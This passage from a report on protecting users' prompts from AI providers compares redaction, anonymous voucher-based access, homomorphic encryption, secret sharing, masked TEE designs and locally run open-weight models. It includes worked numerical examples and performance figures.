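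Non-targetability offers little protection if a determined owner does not care whose prompts it gets. The argument that attacks on single machines cannot be scaled up unnoticed is also weak here, because an owner can attack one server in private, with no time pressure, and use its key to pass off many other machines as genuine. An owner that controls both the servers and the load balancer might also fake the evidence that it distributes requests fairly. Trail of Bits thinks that auditors could catch this only by examining the network itself.

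Apple requires two independent roots of trust, which is the best available defense against a machine's owner. It is less reassuring when the owner also makes the second chip, as Google does with Titan. Google is better placed than any outsider to falsify both roots, though it would have to deceive Apple, risk a valuable contract and rely on every employee involved to keep quiet.

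## Sending less to the provider through redaction, anonymous access and encrypted computation

Confidential hardware still holds the whole prompt in readable form on a machine that someone else owns. Users can rely less on that machine by revealing less to it. They can remove the most sensitive words from a prompt, send it without revealing who they are, or encrypt it so that the provider can compute an answer without decrypting the prompt.

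Methods that hide more from the provider are less practical. Anyone can redact a prompt in moments and send it to any provider, while running even a fairly small model on encrypted text can take more than five minutes per token of the answer.

### Replacing names before sending

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text and replaces them with labels. It runs on the user's computer, so the original text can stay there. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million at a time, and it can process up to 128,000 tokens at once.

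OpenAI built the filter by retraining a text-writing model to label text. The filter processes the whole document in one pass and labels each token that belongs to a personal detail. A second step picks the most consistent sequence of labels, so that the filter does not mask a first name and only half the surname. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Because it uses context, it can mask a private person's name and leave a public figure's in place.

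On a public benchmark whose labelling errors OpenAI had corrected, the filter found 98.08 per cent of the personal details, and 96.79 per cent of what it masked was personal. That is enough to remove most names from a large archive, but it is less reassuring for a single document. If a contract contains 50 personal details and the filter has a 1.92 per cent chance of missing each one, it will catch all 50 only 38 per cent of the time.

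The filter may do much worse on unfamiliar material. In a test on specialised text, its combined score for accuracy and completeness rose from 54 to 96 per cent after OpenAI trained it on a small number of examples. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool and can miss uncommon identifiers. The company recommends adding human review for legal, medical and financial work.

The user's software also has to put the details back into the answer, which it can do by keeping a private table of which label stands for which person. In OpenAI's sample email, the sender and the recipient both become "PRIVATE_PERSON". If a dispute between five people were redacted this way, the model could not determine who owed money to whom. Numbered labels would solve this, but they would also reveal to the provider how many people the dispute involves.

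### What the remaining text gives away

Suppose the lawyer's draft settlement offer contains this passage:

> Margaret Hale runs the last family-owned ferry to the island. She will pay up to $340,000 to the deckhand who was injured when the boat struck the pier on 14 March.

A filter with the same eight categories would leave this:

> PERSON runs the last family-owned ferry to the island. She will pay up to $340,000 to the deckhand who was injured when the boat struck the pier on DATE.

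Anyone who searched the local news for ferry accidents could probably name both sides. The filter has no category for sums of money, so it also leaves in the $340,000, the fact the lawyer most wants to hide. The lawyer could add a rule for sums and change the ferry to "a transport business", but each change gives the model less information. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a model to extract sales figures from a document, which would be impossible if the figures were redacted.

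Details that seem harmless can identify a person when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code could single out 87 per cent of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63 per cent.

Some software replaces ordinary words as well as names. Cape, for example, randomly swaps words for similar ones. It uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that an observer learns little about any one input. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* reports that an attacker could still recover about 85 per cent of the original tokens, compared with more than 97 per cent without protection. Adding more randomness would hide more of the prompt but also change more of its meaning.

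### Paying without giving a name

A provider can answer a prompt without knowing who sent it. It usually identifies the sender from their account, payment card and network address, so an anonymous service has to hide all three.

A relay is a server, run by another company, that hides the user's network address from the provider. It passes on encrypted requests that it cannot read. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for this, Oblivious HTTP, in 2024. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also uses a relay to hide the user's address.

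Payment is harder to hide, because the provider needs to know that somebody has paid. David Chaum solved this in 1982 with the blind signature, which works like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signer never sees the sheet, but the signature on it is genuine. Engineers call the signed items tokens, but this report calls them vouchers to avoid confusion with the tokens of a language model.

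1. The user buys 100 vouchers with a card. The seller, which may be the provider itself, learns the user's name and how many vouchers they bought.

2. The user's device picks a random serial number for each voucher, disguises it and sends it to the seller. The seller signs the disguised number.

3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a serial number the seller has never seen.

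4. The device encrypts the prompt, one voucher and a one-time key so that only the provider can read them, and sends the package to the relay. The relay learns the user's network address and the time and length of the request.

5. The relay forwards the package. The provider decrypts it, checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used that serial number before. It learns what the prompt says, but sees only the relay's address.

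6. The provider encrypts the answer with the one-time key and returns it through the relay.

An example with small numbers shows how the disguise in steps 2 and 3 works. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The seller signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

The device picks the serial number 5 and the random disguise 2. It cubes the disguise to get 8, then multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. The seller signs 7 by raising it to the 7th power, which leaves 28 when divided by 33. The device then divides 28 by the disguise, 2, to get 14. Since 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5 when divided by 33, 14 is a valid signature on the serial number 5.

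The seller saw only 7 and 28. Another customer's serial number could have produced the 7 with a different disguise, so the seller could not work out who owns voucher 5 even with unlimited computing power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long to prevent forgery.

### Who could undo the anonymity

The arrangement depends on the companies not pooling their records.

| Who cooperates | What they can work out |
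|---|---|
| Relay and provider | Which network address sent which prompt |
| Seller and relay | When a named customer used the service, if the customer bought the vouchers from the same address |
| Seller and provider | Usually nothing, unless the customer spends a voucher moments after buying it |
| All three | Who sent which prompt |

The seller and the provider can safely be the same company because the mathematics protects the user from both. The company could still mark one customer's vouchers by signing them with a special key, so devices need to check that everyone gets the same public key.

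No mathematical barrier stops the relay and the provider from cooperating. A court could order both to hand over their logs, and a new owner of the provider could buy the relay. But if the relay deletes its logs quickly, neither the court nor the new owner could use them to trace earlier requests.

Some services have only one intermediary. DuckDuckGo, the search company, launched a chat service in 2024 that forwards prompts to other companies' models without the user's network address. This hides the user from the model's provider, but the user has to trust the intermediary with both the address and the text.

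Anonymity also weakens over a long conversation. The model needs the earlier messages to answer the next one, so the provider knows they all came from the same person. If the lawyer signs one message with their name, the provider can attach the name to the whole conversation. Memory that carries over between conversations would link those conversations too.

Providers have a reason to refuse anonymous access to their strongest models. If a provider cannot tell which requests come from the same person, it will miss attacks spread over several conversations, like the thief's in the earlier example. Vouchers let the provider limit how many requests each customer makes, but they don't reveal which customer is misusing the model.

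### Identifying people from what they write

A prompt sent without an account or address still contains the user's own words. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer personal details such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The researchers found that existing anonymisation tools did not prevent such inferences.

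In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues went beyond guessing a person's traits to identifying the person. Their system used language models to pick out identifying clues in someone's posts, search for similar profiles and compare the closest candidates. At best, it found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. An agent with web access also identified some people from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details.

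These people had written many posts or given long interviews, so the results overstate the danger to someone who asks one short question. A lawyer who uses an anonymous service every day is much more exposed. The chats of named account holders may also give the provider an unusually good set of texts for comparison. Someone who used an ordinary account for a year before switching to anonymous access has left the provider a long sample of their writing, interests and work.

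### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without the key. The user's device decrypts the result and gets the answer that the original numbers would have given. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme capable of any computation.

A toy version of a scheme from 2010 shows the principle. The secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the user's device adds a random multiple of 1,001 and a small random multiple of 10. To decrypt, it finds the remainder after dividing by 1,001 and keeps its last digit.

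| Step | Number the server sees | Remainder | Decrypted digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 2 | 5,027 | 22 | 2 |
| Encrypt 3 | 8,021 | 13 | 3 |
| Add them | 13,048 | 35 | 5 |
| Multiply them | 40,321,567 | 286 | 6 |
| Multiply by the encrypted 3 again | 323,419,288,907 | 715 | 5, but the right answer is 8 |

The server never learns the 2 or the 3. The last row fails because the small random amounts, called noise, grow with each multiplication. By then, the true remainder would have been 3,718, which is larger than the key.

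Real schemes therefore refresh their encrypted numbers before the noise gets too large, a step called bootstrapping. In effect, the server runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted number using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a fresh encryption of the same value. Bootstrapping is slow. In the text-generation system from *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), it took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds each layer of the model needed on a GPU.

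### Splitting a secret between servers

Secret sharing avoids encryption keys by splitting each number between servers that different organisations run. Suppose the secret is 7 and the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The user's device picks a random share, 62, for server A and gives server B 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which ends in 07. Each share on its own is a random number.

To multiply the secret by a model weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3 and keeps the last two digits. Server A gets 186 and keeps 86, and server B gets 135 and keeps 35. The user's device adds 86 and 35 to get 121 and keeps 21, which is 3 × 7.

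Multiplying two secrets, such as 7 and 5, requires the servers to communicate. A dealer first gives them shares of two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and of their product, 6. The servers then reveal to each other only the differences, 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. They learn nothing about the secrets from these differences because they don't know the 2 and the 3. They can then use their shares to compute 6 + (5 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 2) = 35.

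The servers need fresh random numbers for every such multiplication, and a language model performs a huge number of them. Much of the overhead of secret sharing comes from preparing these random numbers and sending messages between the servers. In some versions, the user's own device replaces one of the servers. The user then doesn't have to trust a second company, but their internet connection has to carry all the traffic.

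### Why some steps of a language model are so slow

Most of a model's computation is linear. It multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results, which both methods can do fairly directly. Between these steps, the model applies non-linear functions. One of them, softmax, uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to one. Others need square roots or smooth curves.

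The most widely used encryption scheme for this purpose, CKKS, can only add and multiply, so engineers replace other functions with polynomials (sums of powers) that approximate them over a limited range. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 approximates the exponential function well near zero. At *x* = 1, it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, but at *x* = 5, it gives 39 instead of 148.

A wider range of inputs requires a polynomial with higher powers, which means more multiplications in a row and more refreshing. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* that a few extreme values inside the model can make it necessary to use a polynomial that takes more computation for every value. They reduce the problem by starting each input with a fixed public prefix and spreading the extreme values across many positions.

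In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that non-linear steps took more than 70 per cent of the time needed to generate a token in an earlier system. They combined two encryption schemes to speed up these steps. CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted object, which suits the many exponentials in softmax. TFHE looks up a single encrypted number in a table, which suits the one division that follows. For a list of 1,024 scores, softmax took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone, and 22.2 seconds with CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the division.

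These functions are also difficult for secret sharing, but for a different reason. A share of 62 does not reveal whether the secret is large or small, so the servers must exchange several rounds of messages to make even a simple comparison. Each round is quick within one data centre but much slower between distant cities.

### Time and data for each token

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 such systems. The first five rows below come from that review, and the four private systems in those rows ran models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The last two ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

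| System | Method | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, 70 billion parameters | None | Tens of milliseconds | A few bytes of text |
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of material prepared in advance |
| PUMA | Three servers on a fast local network | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | User and provider, with both techniques | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
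| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption | 52 seconds in batches of 32; about 28 minutes alone | Encrypted input and result only |
| Cachemir | Homomorphic encryption | 1.6 minutes | Encrypted input and result only |
| ROSETTA | Homomorphic encryption | 5.2–6.8 minutes | Encrypted input and result only |

The rows are not a fair ranking. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, because the papers use different hardware, networks, models and security assumptions. SIGMA's times, for example, leave out the preparation. When the ROSETTA team rebuilt Cachemir and tested it and ROSETTA on the same GPU, Cachemir took 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token, at least five times its published figure.

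ROSETTA's times also exclude the time spent reading the prompt. Fan and colleagues measured that step separately, and it took 366 seconds on one H100 GPU for a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. That was 4.5 times as fast as an older method on the same hardware.

At ROSETTA's fastest speed, a 200-token answer would occupy a GPU for about 17 hours. If the GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, the answer costs about $35. An ordinary service would produce it in a few seconds for a fraction of a cent.

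Newer designs based on secret sharing are improving too. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a 25.7 per cent gain over SIGMA on BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines encryption with secret sharing and reports running 1.3 to 9.8 times as fast as earlier combinations, also on relatively small models.

Encrypted computation is much harder with larger models. The largest model any reviewed system had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while models run without it have passed a trillion. Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need between two minutes and several hours per token. The systems that exchange data would send 18 to 58 GB per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

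Overall, they estimate a slowdown of 1,000 to 100,000 times. If private systems doubled in speed every year and ordinary ones stood still, a 10,000-fold gap would take about 13 years to close. Specialised chips might shorten that. For now, encrypted computation is practical mainly for small models and short tasks, such as sorting a sensitive message into one of a few categories.

### Disguising numbers instead of encrypting them

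Several designs that need less computation use a trusted execution environment (TEE) for the sensitive steps and ordinary GPUs for the heavy multiplication. The GPUs belong to the provider and are unprotected, so the TEE disguises the numbers before sending them to the GPUs.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* proposes Talaria, a system that adds a random mask to each number. Suppose the true value is 7, the mask is 47 and the secret model weight is 3. The TEE sends 7 + 47 = 54, and the GPU returns 3 × 54 = 162. To recover 3 × 7, the TEE has to subtract 3 × 47, but it does not know the weight.

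To get around this, the provider multiplies a few public numbers by the weight in advance. If the public numbers are 20 and 7, it returns 60 and 21. The TEE secretly combines two of the first number with one of the second to make its mask, 2 × 20 + 7 = 47. The matching correction is 2 × 60 + 21 = 141, and 162 − 141 = 21, which is 3 × 7. The TEE can therefore remove the mask without needing the weight, while the provider never learns which combination it used. The real system uses long lists of numbers instead of single ones.

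Talaria gave the same answers as the unprotected model. Without masks, an attacker who saw the intermediate values could reconstruct more than 97 per cent of prompt tokens, because a provider that knows the model can learn which tokens produce which values. Masks reduced this to an average of 1.34 per cent.

That result is encouraging, but it does not settle whether the design is secure, because researchers had developed the attacks against other systems. In the formal argument for Talaria's security, the masks are random in every dimension, but the TEE builds them from a smaller number of public patterns. Independent cryptographers should examine that difference before anyone relies on the system to protect secrets.

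SpliTEE masks values with random noise from differential privacy and removes the noise after the GPU has done the multiplication. Batan Arachchige and colleagues reconstructed prompts from unmasked values with almost 80 per cent accuracy. With the noise added, the same attack recovered no more than an unrelated prompt would have revealed.

The noise can't be too large, because computers keep only a fixed number of digits. A machine that keeps seven digits would store 0.1234567 + 10,000 as 10,000.12, and subtracting the 10,000 would leave only 0.12. SpliTEE therefore has to use enough noise to hide the prompt, but not so much that it makes the answer inaccurate. An older system, Slalom, avoids the problem by rounding the model's numbers first. This loses some accuracy, but Slalom can also check whether the GPU did the multiplication correctly.

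Das and colleagues report severe attacks in 2026 on systems that disguise data in other ways, by shuffling values or by sending intermediate results without cryptographic protection. One attack recovered the model's secret weights despite the shuffling, and another reconstructed users' inputs.

Like Talaria, SpliTEE assumes an honest-but-curious provider and leaves attacks on the TEE's hardware out of scope. A cloud company that can break into the TEE, as in the attacks described in the previous section, could read the prompt there in plaintext without removing the masks.

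These designs were more attractive when TEEs ran only on slow main processors. On models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, SpliTEE is nearly twice as fast as running the whole model in Intel's TDX. *SecureInfer* (2025), another split design, took 2.06 times as long as an unprotected GPU. GPUs with a confidential mode now run large models with performance losses of a few per cent in good conditions. Splitting the work still makes sense for a provider that has only ordinary GPUs or a user who doesn't want to rely on NVIDIA's protection.

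### What a later owner could recover

Suppose a provider has secretly stored every request it received in 2026, and a new owner takes it over in 2031. How much the new owner can learn depends on what users sent.

If the lawyer used homomorphic encryption, the archive contains only encrypted numbers, and the key never left the lawyer's computer. New management, new terms of service or a court order to the provider would not make the numbers readable. ROSETTA uses settings that would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break with the best known methods, though a mathematical discovery could lower that number. The lawyer's software still has to protect the key, and it should delete old keys so that a later update cannot leak them.

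Most of the research offers weaker protection against a provider that cheats while it is answering. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 are designed for parties that all follow the procedure, and only four for parties that do not. A malicious server could, for example, return wrong answers and might learn something from how the user reacts.

Secret sharing protects old prompts only as long as the shares stay apart. If both servers kept their records, anyone who acquired both companies could add 62 to 45 and recover the secret. Users need the servers to delete their shares but cannot confirm the deletion.

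Redacted and anonymous prompts become easier to identify over time. The new owner could search them again each year with better models and more public information. If a newspaper reported the ferry accident months after the lawyer sent the draft, the missing name would be easy to fill in, and the lawyer could no longer redact more of the draft.

The risk also depends on how long the information stays sensitive. The highest sum Margaret Hale would pay is useful to her opponent until the case settles but of little use afterwards, so redaction may protect it for long enough. A patient's genetic disease remains sensitive for life and may affect their children too.

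## Running the model on the user's own device

Users who run the model on their own computer send the provider nothing, whereas redaction, anonymous access and encrypted computation all still send it some data. The lawyer could download a model, disconnect the laptop from the internet and paste in the draft settlement offer, and the company that trained the model would never learn that the draft existed.

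Running a model on the user's own device requires an open-weight model, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. The models that fit on a good laptop score about as well as the best hosted models from nine to twelve months earlier. The strongest open-weight models are closer to the best hosted models, but they need a server.

### What a downloaded copy changes

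Once the weights are on the user's disk, the developer cannot delete them or change how they work. The developer also never receives the user's prompts, so changes to its privacy policy don't affect them, and the developer has no chats to sell in a bankruptcy or preserve under a court order.

Investigators can still get the data from the user. In the *Heppner* case, agents found the defendant's AI documents by searching his home. But people usually know when someone searches their home, whereas a provider may receive an order that forbids it to tell the user.

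Using an open-weight model through its developer's website gives none of this protection, because the prompts go to the developer's servers. A model built into a phone's operating system runs on the device, but the phone's maker chooses the model and can replace it in the next update.

### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold the model's weights in memory while it runs:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

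Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, these would take up 54 GB. The actual size is 55.6 GB (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). That is too much for most laptops, so people round each weight to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values. The 4-bit version that Willison ran took up 16.8 GB. This is about 5 bits per weight, because such files also store scaling factors and keep some weights more precise.

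The computer also stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation. A model with 64 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per number, would need about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A case file of 20,000 tokens would therefore need about 5 GB on top of the weights.

### How fast it can answer

To generate each token, the processor has to read all the weights it will use from memory. When a computer serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling on speed:

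tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose the lawyer's laptop has 32 GB of memory and reads from it at 270 GB per second, which is fast for a laptop. The 16.8 GB model fits, even with the 20,000-token case file. It can generate at most 270 ÷ 16.8, or about 16, tokens per second, so a 600-word answer of about 800 tokens takes at least 50 seconds. With the case file loaded, the processor also has to read the intermediate results, which lowers the maximum to about 12 tokens per second.

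When reading the prompt, the processor can handle many tokens each time it loads the weights, so the limit is instead how fast it does arithmetic. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, so the model needs about 540 trillion operations for a 10,000-token prompt. A laptop that does 10 trillion operations a second would take 54 seconds to begin its answer.

Users wait several times longer when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. When Willison asked a 17 GB Qwen model on a local machine to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it took 21 minutes with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it took 137 seconds to produce 3,715 tokens, or 27 per second, but the drawing was worse.

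Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. They need memory for all their weights but read only the active ones. *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* reports about 4.5 tokens per second from a 27-billion-parameter model that uses every weight, and 35 to 40 on the same machine from a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only 3 billion at a time. The second model reads about a ninth as many weights per token and runs eight or nine times as fast, much as the formula predicts.

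A phone has less memory and reads it more slowly. Suppose it has 8 GB, shared with the operating system and other apps, and can read 60 GB per second. A 4-bit version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, with 4 billion parameters, takes up 2.8 GB and could generate at most 21 tokens per second. The 27-billion-parameter model would fit into 5 GB only at 1.5 bits per weight, which allows fewer than three possible values per weight.

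Hosted models are cheaper to run than local ones partly because a provider can read the weights from memory once and use them to produce tokens for dozens of customers, while a home computer reads them for one person.

### Phones, workstations and company servers

Three large open-weight models released in late 2026 are far too big for a consumer machine. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, and would need about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per weight. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and its smallest download is 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. The Next Web reports that Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, which would need about 500 GB at 4 bits.

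| Machine | A model it can hold | Size of weights | Who controls the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8 GB | Nemotron-3-Nano, 4 billion parameters, 4-bit | 2.8 GB | The user, within the phone maker's limits |
| Laptop with 32 GB | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, 4-bit | 16.8 GB | The user |
| Workstation with a 96 GB graphics card | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, 16-bit | 55.6 GB | The user or a small firm |
| Server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, about 1,440 GB in all | Amazon Ergo, 1.1 trillion, 4-bit | 626 GB | A company's administrators |

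Running the model on a company server hides prompts from the AI provider, but the employer's administrators can still read them. If the employer rents the server from a cloud host, it must also trust the host or use a trusted execution environment.

Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would in practice need more than one, which a bank can afford but a two-person law firm cannot. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) confirms that customers can run Ergo on their own hardware. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying it was unclear how easy this would be at first, because Amazon had optimised the model for its own chips.

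A smaller machine can pay for itself if the user has enough work for it. Ellis (2026) writes in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that the workstation card he bought for his software business paid for itself within two or three months. Other users argue that hardware is so expensive that renting makes more sense for anyone who doesn't process a lot of text every day.

### How far behind the models are

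*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day that a publicly available hosted model reached each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other estimates are longer. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the gap on its own tests. In May 2026, its *Open-weight models* page put the average lag since January at four months. In October, the page put the lag in cyber security at six to seven months.

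The gap also varies greatly between tasks. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo, it published comparisons with other models, including Anthropic's hosted models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 84.4 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 75.2 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 |
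| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 70.2 | 61.2 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 |
| Very long tasks (Amazon's own test) | 72.6 | 60.1 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 |

All three open-weight models scored higher than Fable 5.2 on professional work, but on very long tasks Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high as the best of them. Amazon ran most of these tests itself, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on Amazon's own test should be treated with some caution, but the gap between open and hosted models on that test is too wide to be explained by Amazon's involvement. Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

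The models that fit on a laptop are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on one high-end gaming GPU could match the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) relays a more recent comparison from an online discussion. Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 153 on Epoch's index, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 152 in November 2025, a lag of about nine months. By December 2026, Opus 4.5 was more than a year old, but some users were already running a newer Qwen4 model, so the current lag may be shorter.

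Some users in that discussion disagreed with the comparison. One found that Qwen 3.8 got stuck in loops of second-guessing and ranked it with Anthropic's smallest models. Another, who designs radio systems, used local models only for supporting work such as scripts and user interfaces. Ellis had reported invented facts and similar loops in earlier Qwen models, and would not let them run unsupervised. He found these faults most often when he compressed a model to fit a consumer GPU. A workstation that can hold the full 16-bit weights may therefore give better results than a laptop running the same model.

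Local models are improving quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calculates that the best score achievable on a laptop doubled every 10.7 months up to May 2026, although laptops had barely changed. Most of the gain came from mixture-of-experts designs and stronger compression. Hosted models improved too, so a user who waits gets a better local model, but not necessarily one that matches the hosted models.

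The gap may not matter much for the settlement offer, because tightening a two-page draft is a short task and the lawyer will read every word of the result anyway. Running an agent that has to search thousands of documents for several hours is much harder on a laptop.

### How data can still leave the device

An app can run a model locally and still send data elsewhere. Apple's devices, for example, send a request to Apple's cloud if it is too complex for the on-device model. The user may not notice which requests stay on the device.

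Search and other tools also send data off the device. If the lawyer asks a local model to look up similar injury claims, it might search the web for "deckhand injured ferry pier 14 March settlement". The search company then gets the most identifying facts in the draft, along with the lawyer's network address. Redacting the draft first would help, as it does with a hosted model.

A model's weights cannot send data by themselves because they are only numbers, but the software that runs them can. Many apps send their developers telemetry, automatic reports on how people use the software and when it crashes. A crash report can contain whatever was in memory at the time, including part of a prompt. An automatic update could add such reporting to an app that had none.

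Some models also come with their own code. One of the sample scripts on Moonshot's page for Kimi K3.1 Pro tells the user's computer to run code downloaded with the model. A user who runs the script relies on Moonshot for the code as well as the weights. That code could in principle send the user's prompts back to Moonshot, though anyone can read it before running it.

Blocking the software's internet access prevents all of these leaks while the block lasts. The user loses web search and other online tools, but doesn't have to trust a privacy policy, an attestation report or a chipmaker.

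### What stays in memory and on disk

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (September 2026), Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama examined what happens to prompts that never leave the computer. They put a new random code in each prompt, ran the prompt through a local model and then searched the computer for the code. They used four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and two popular apps, LM Studio and Ollama.

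The study assumes three kinds of attacker: another program running under the same user account, another authorised user of a shared model server, and someone who supplies a malicious model file. None of them is a remote AI provider that receives the prompts.

After each answer, 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt remained in the program's memory, because the software had copied the text at several stages of processing and released the memory without erasing it. When 12 people used the same running program in turn, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of them. Changing the software to erase some of this memory removed 69 per cent of the leftover text, but the researchers could still recover prompts from the same 11 people. Running part of the model on a GPU didn't solve the problem, because the main processor still prepared the text. After the program shut down, the researchers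 found no prompts in the memory they had examined, so quitting the app is a useful precaution.

LM Studio also wrote prompts to an unencrypted log file, where the researchers found them days later. A setting for logging sensitive data was on in their installation, and turning it off stopped the logging. The researchers found no such copies from Ollama. If someone stole or seized the lawyer's laptop, they could find the prompt in the log even if the lawyer had deleted the draft.

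The most serious flaw was in llama.cpp, widely used software for running local models. If an administrator had enabled saving conversations, one authorised user of a shared server could load another's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. Even without that option, the server answered faster when someone had already sent a prompt with the same opening, so an attacker could test guesses about what others had asked. Both problems matter for a company that runs one server for all its staff. Someone working alone on a laptop has no other users to worry about, unless the model server is open to the internet. On 4 July, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone could reach.

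In the test, llama.cpp rejected every malicious model file. A 24-hour automated search with more than 12 million attempts found no way past its checks, although this does not rule out an undiscovered flaw.

The study is largely reassuring for a user worried about an AI provider. In 205 sessions with Ollama on an isolated network, the researchers saw no attempt to contact an outside server. They also did not see LM Studio send out any prompts. They tested particular versions while those versions were answering prompts, so the results may not hold after an update. A malicious program on the same computer is a real danger, but it could often also read the lawyer's original document, whichever model the lawyer used.

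### If the developer changes its mind

A developer of open-weight models can lose interest in giving them away if it finds that hosting earns more, or if a new owner wants to keep the best model exclusive. It can then stop publishing weights, attach stricter licences to later versions, or offer new features only through its hosted service.

Developers already use some of this control. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a hosted service, but promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It kept the promise, and others could then run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). For the 12 days before the weights were released, anyone who wanted to use the model had to send their prompts to Moonshot's service.

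Licences matter most to people who cannot run the largest models themselves. In a July post on the earlier Kimi K3, Willison (2026) quotes a clause that applies to companies offering the model as a service. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. The clause would not affect a lawyer running a model on a laptop. At the time, customers could choose among seven hosts for Kimi K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, but a stricter licence on a later version could leave them with only Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo each have their own licence, so users need to check the terms of every release.

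None of this stops an old copy from working. The model that tightened a settlement offer in 2026 will do it just as well in 2030 on the same laptop, if the user keeps compatible software. Because of flaws like the one in llama.cpp, the user should still install security fixes for that software, which can be done without replacing the weights.

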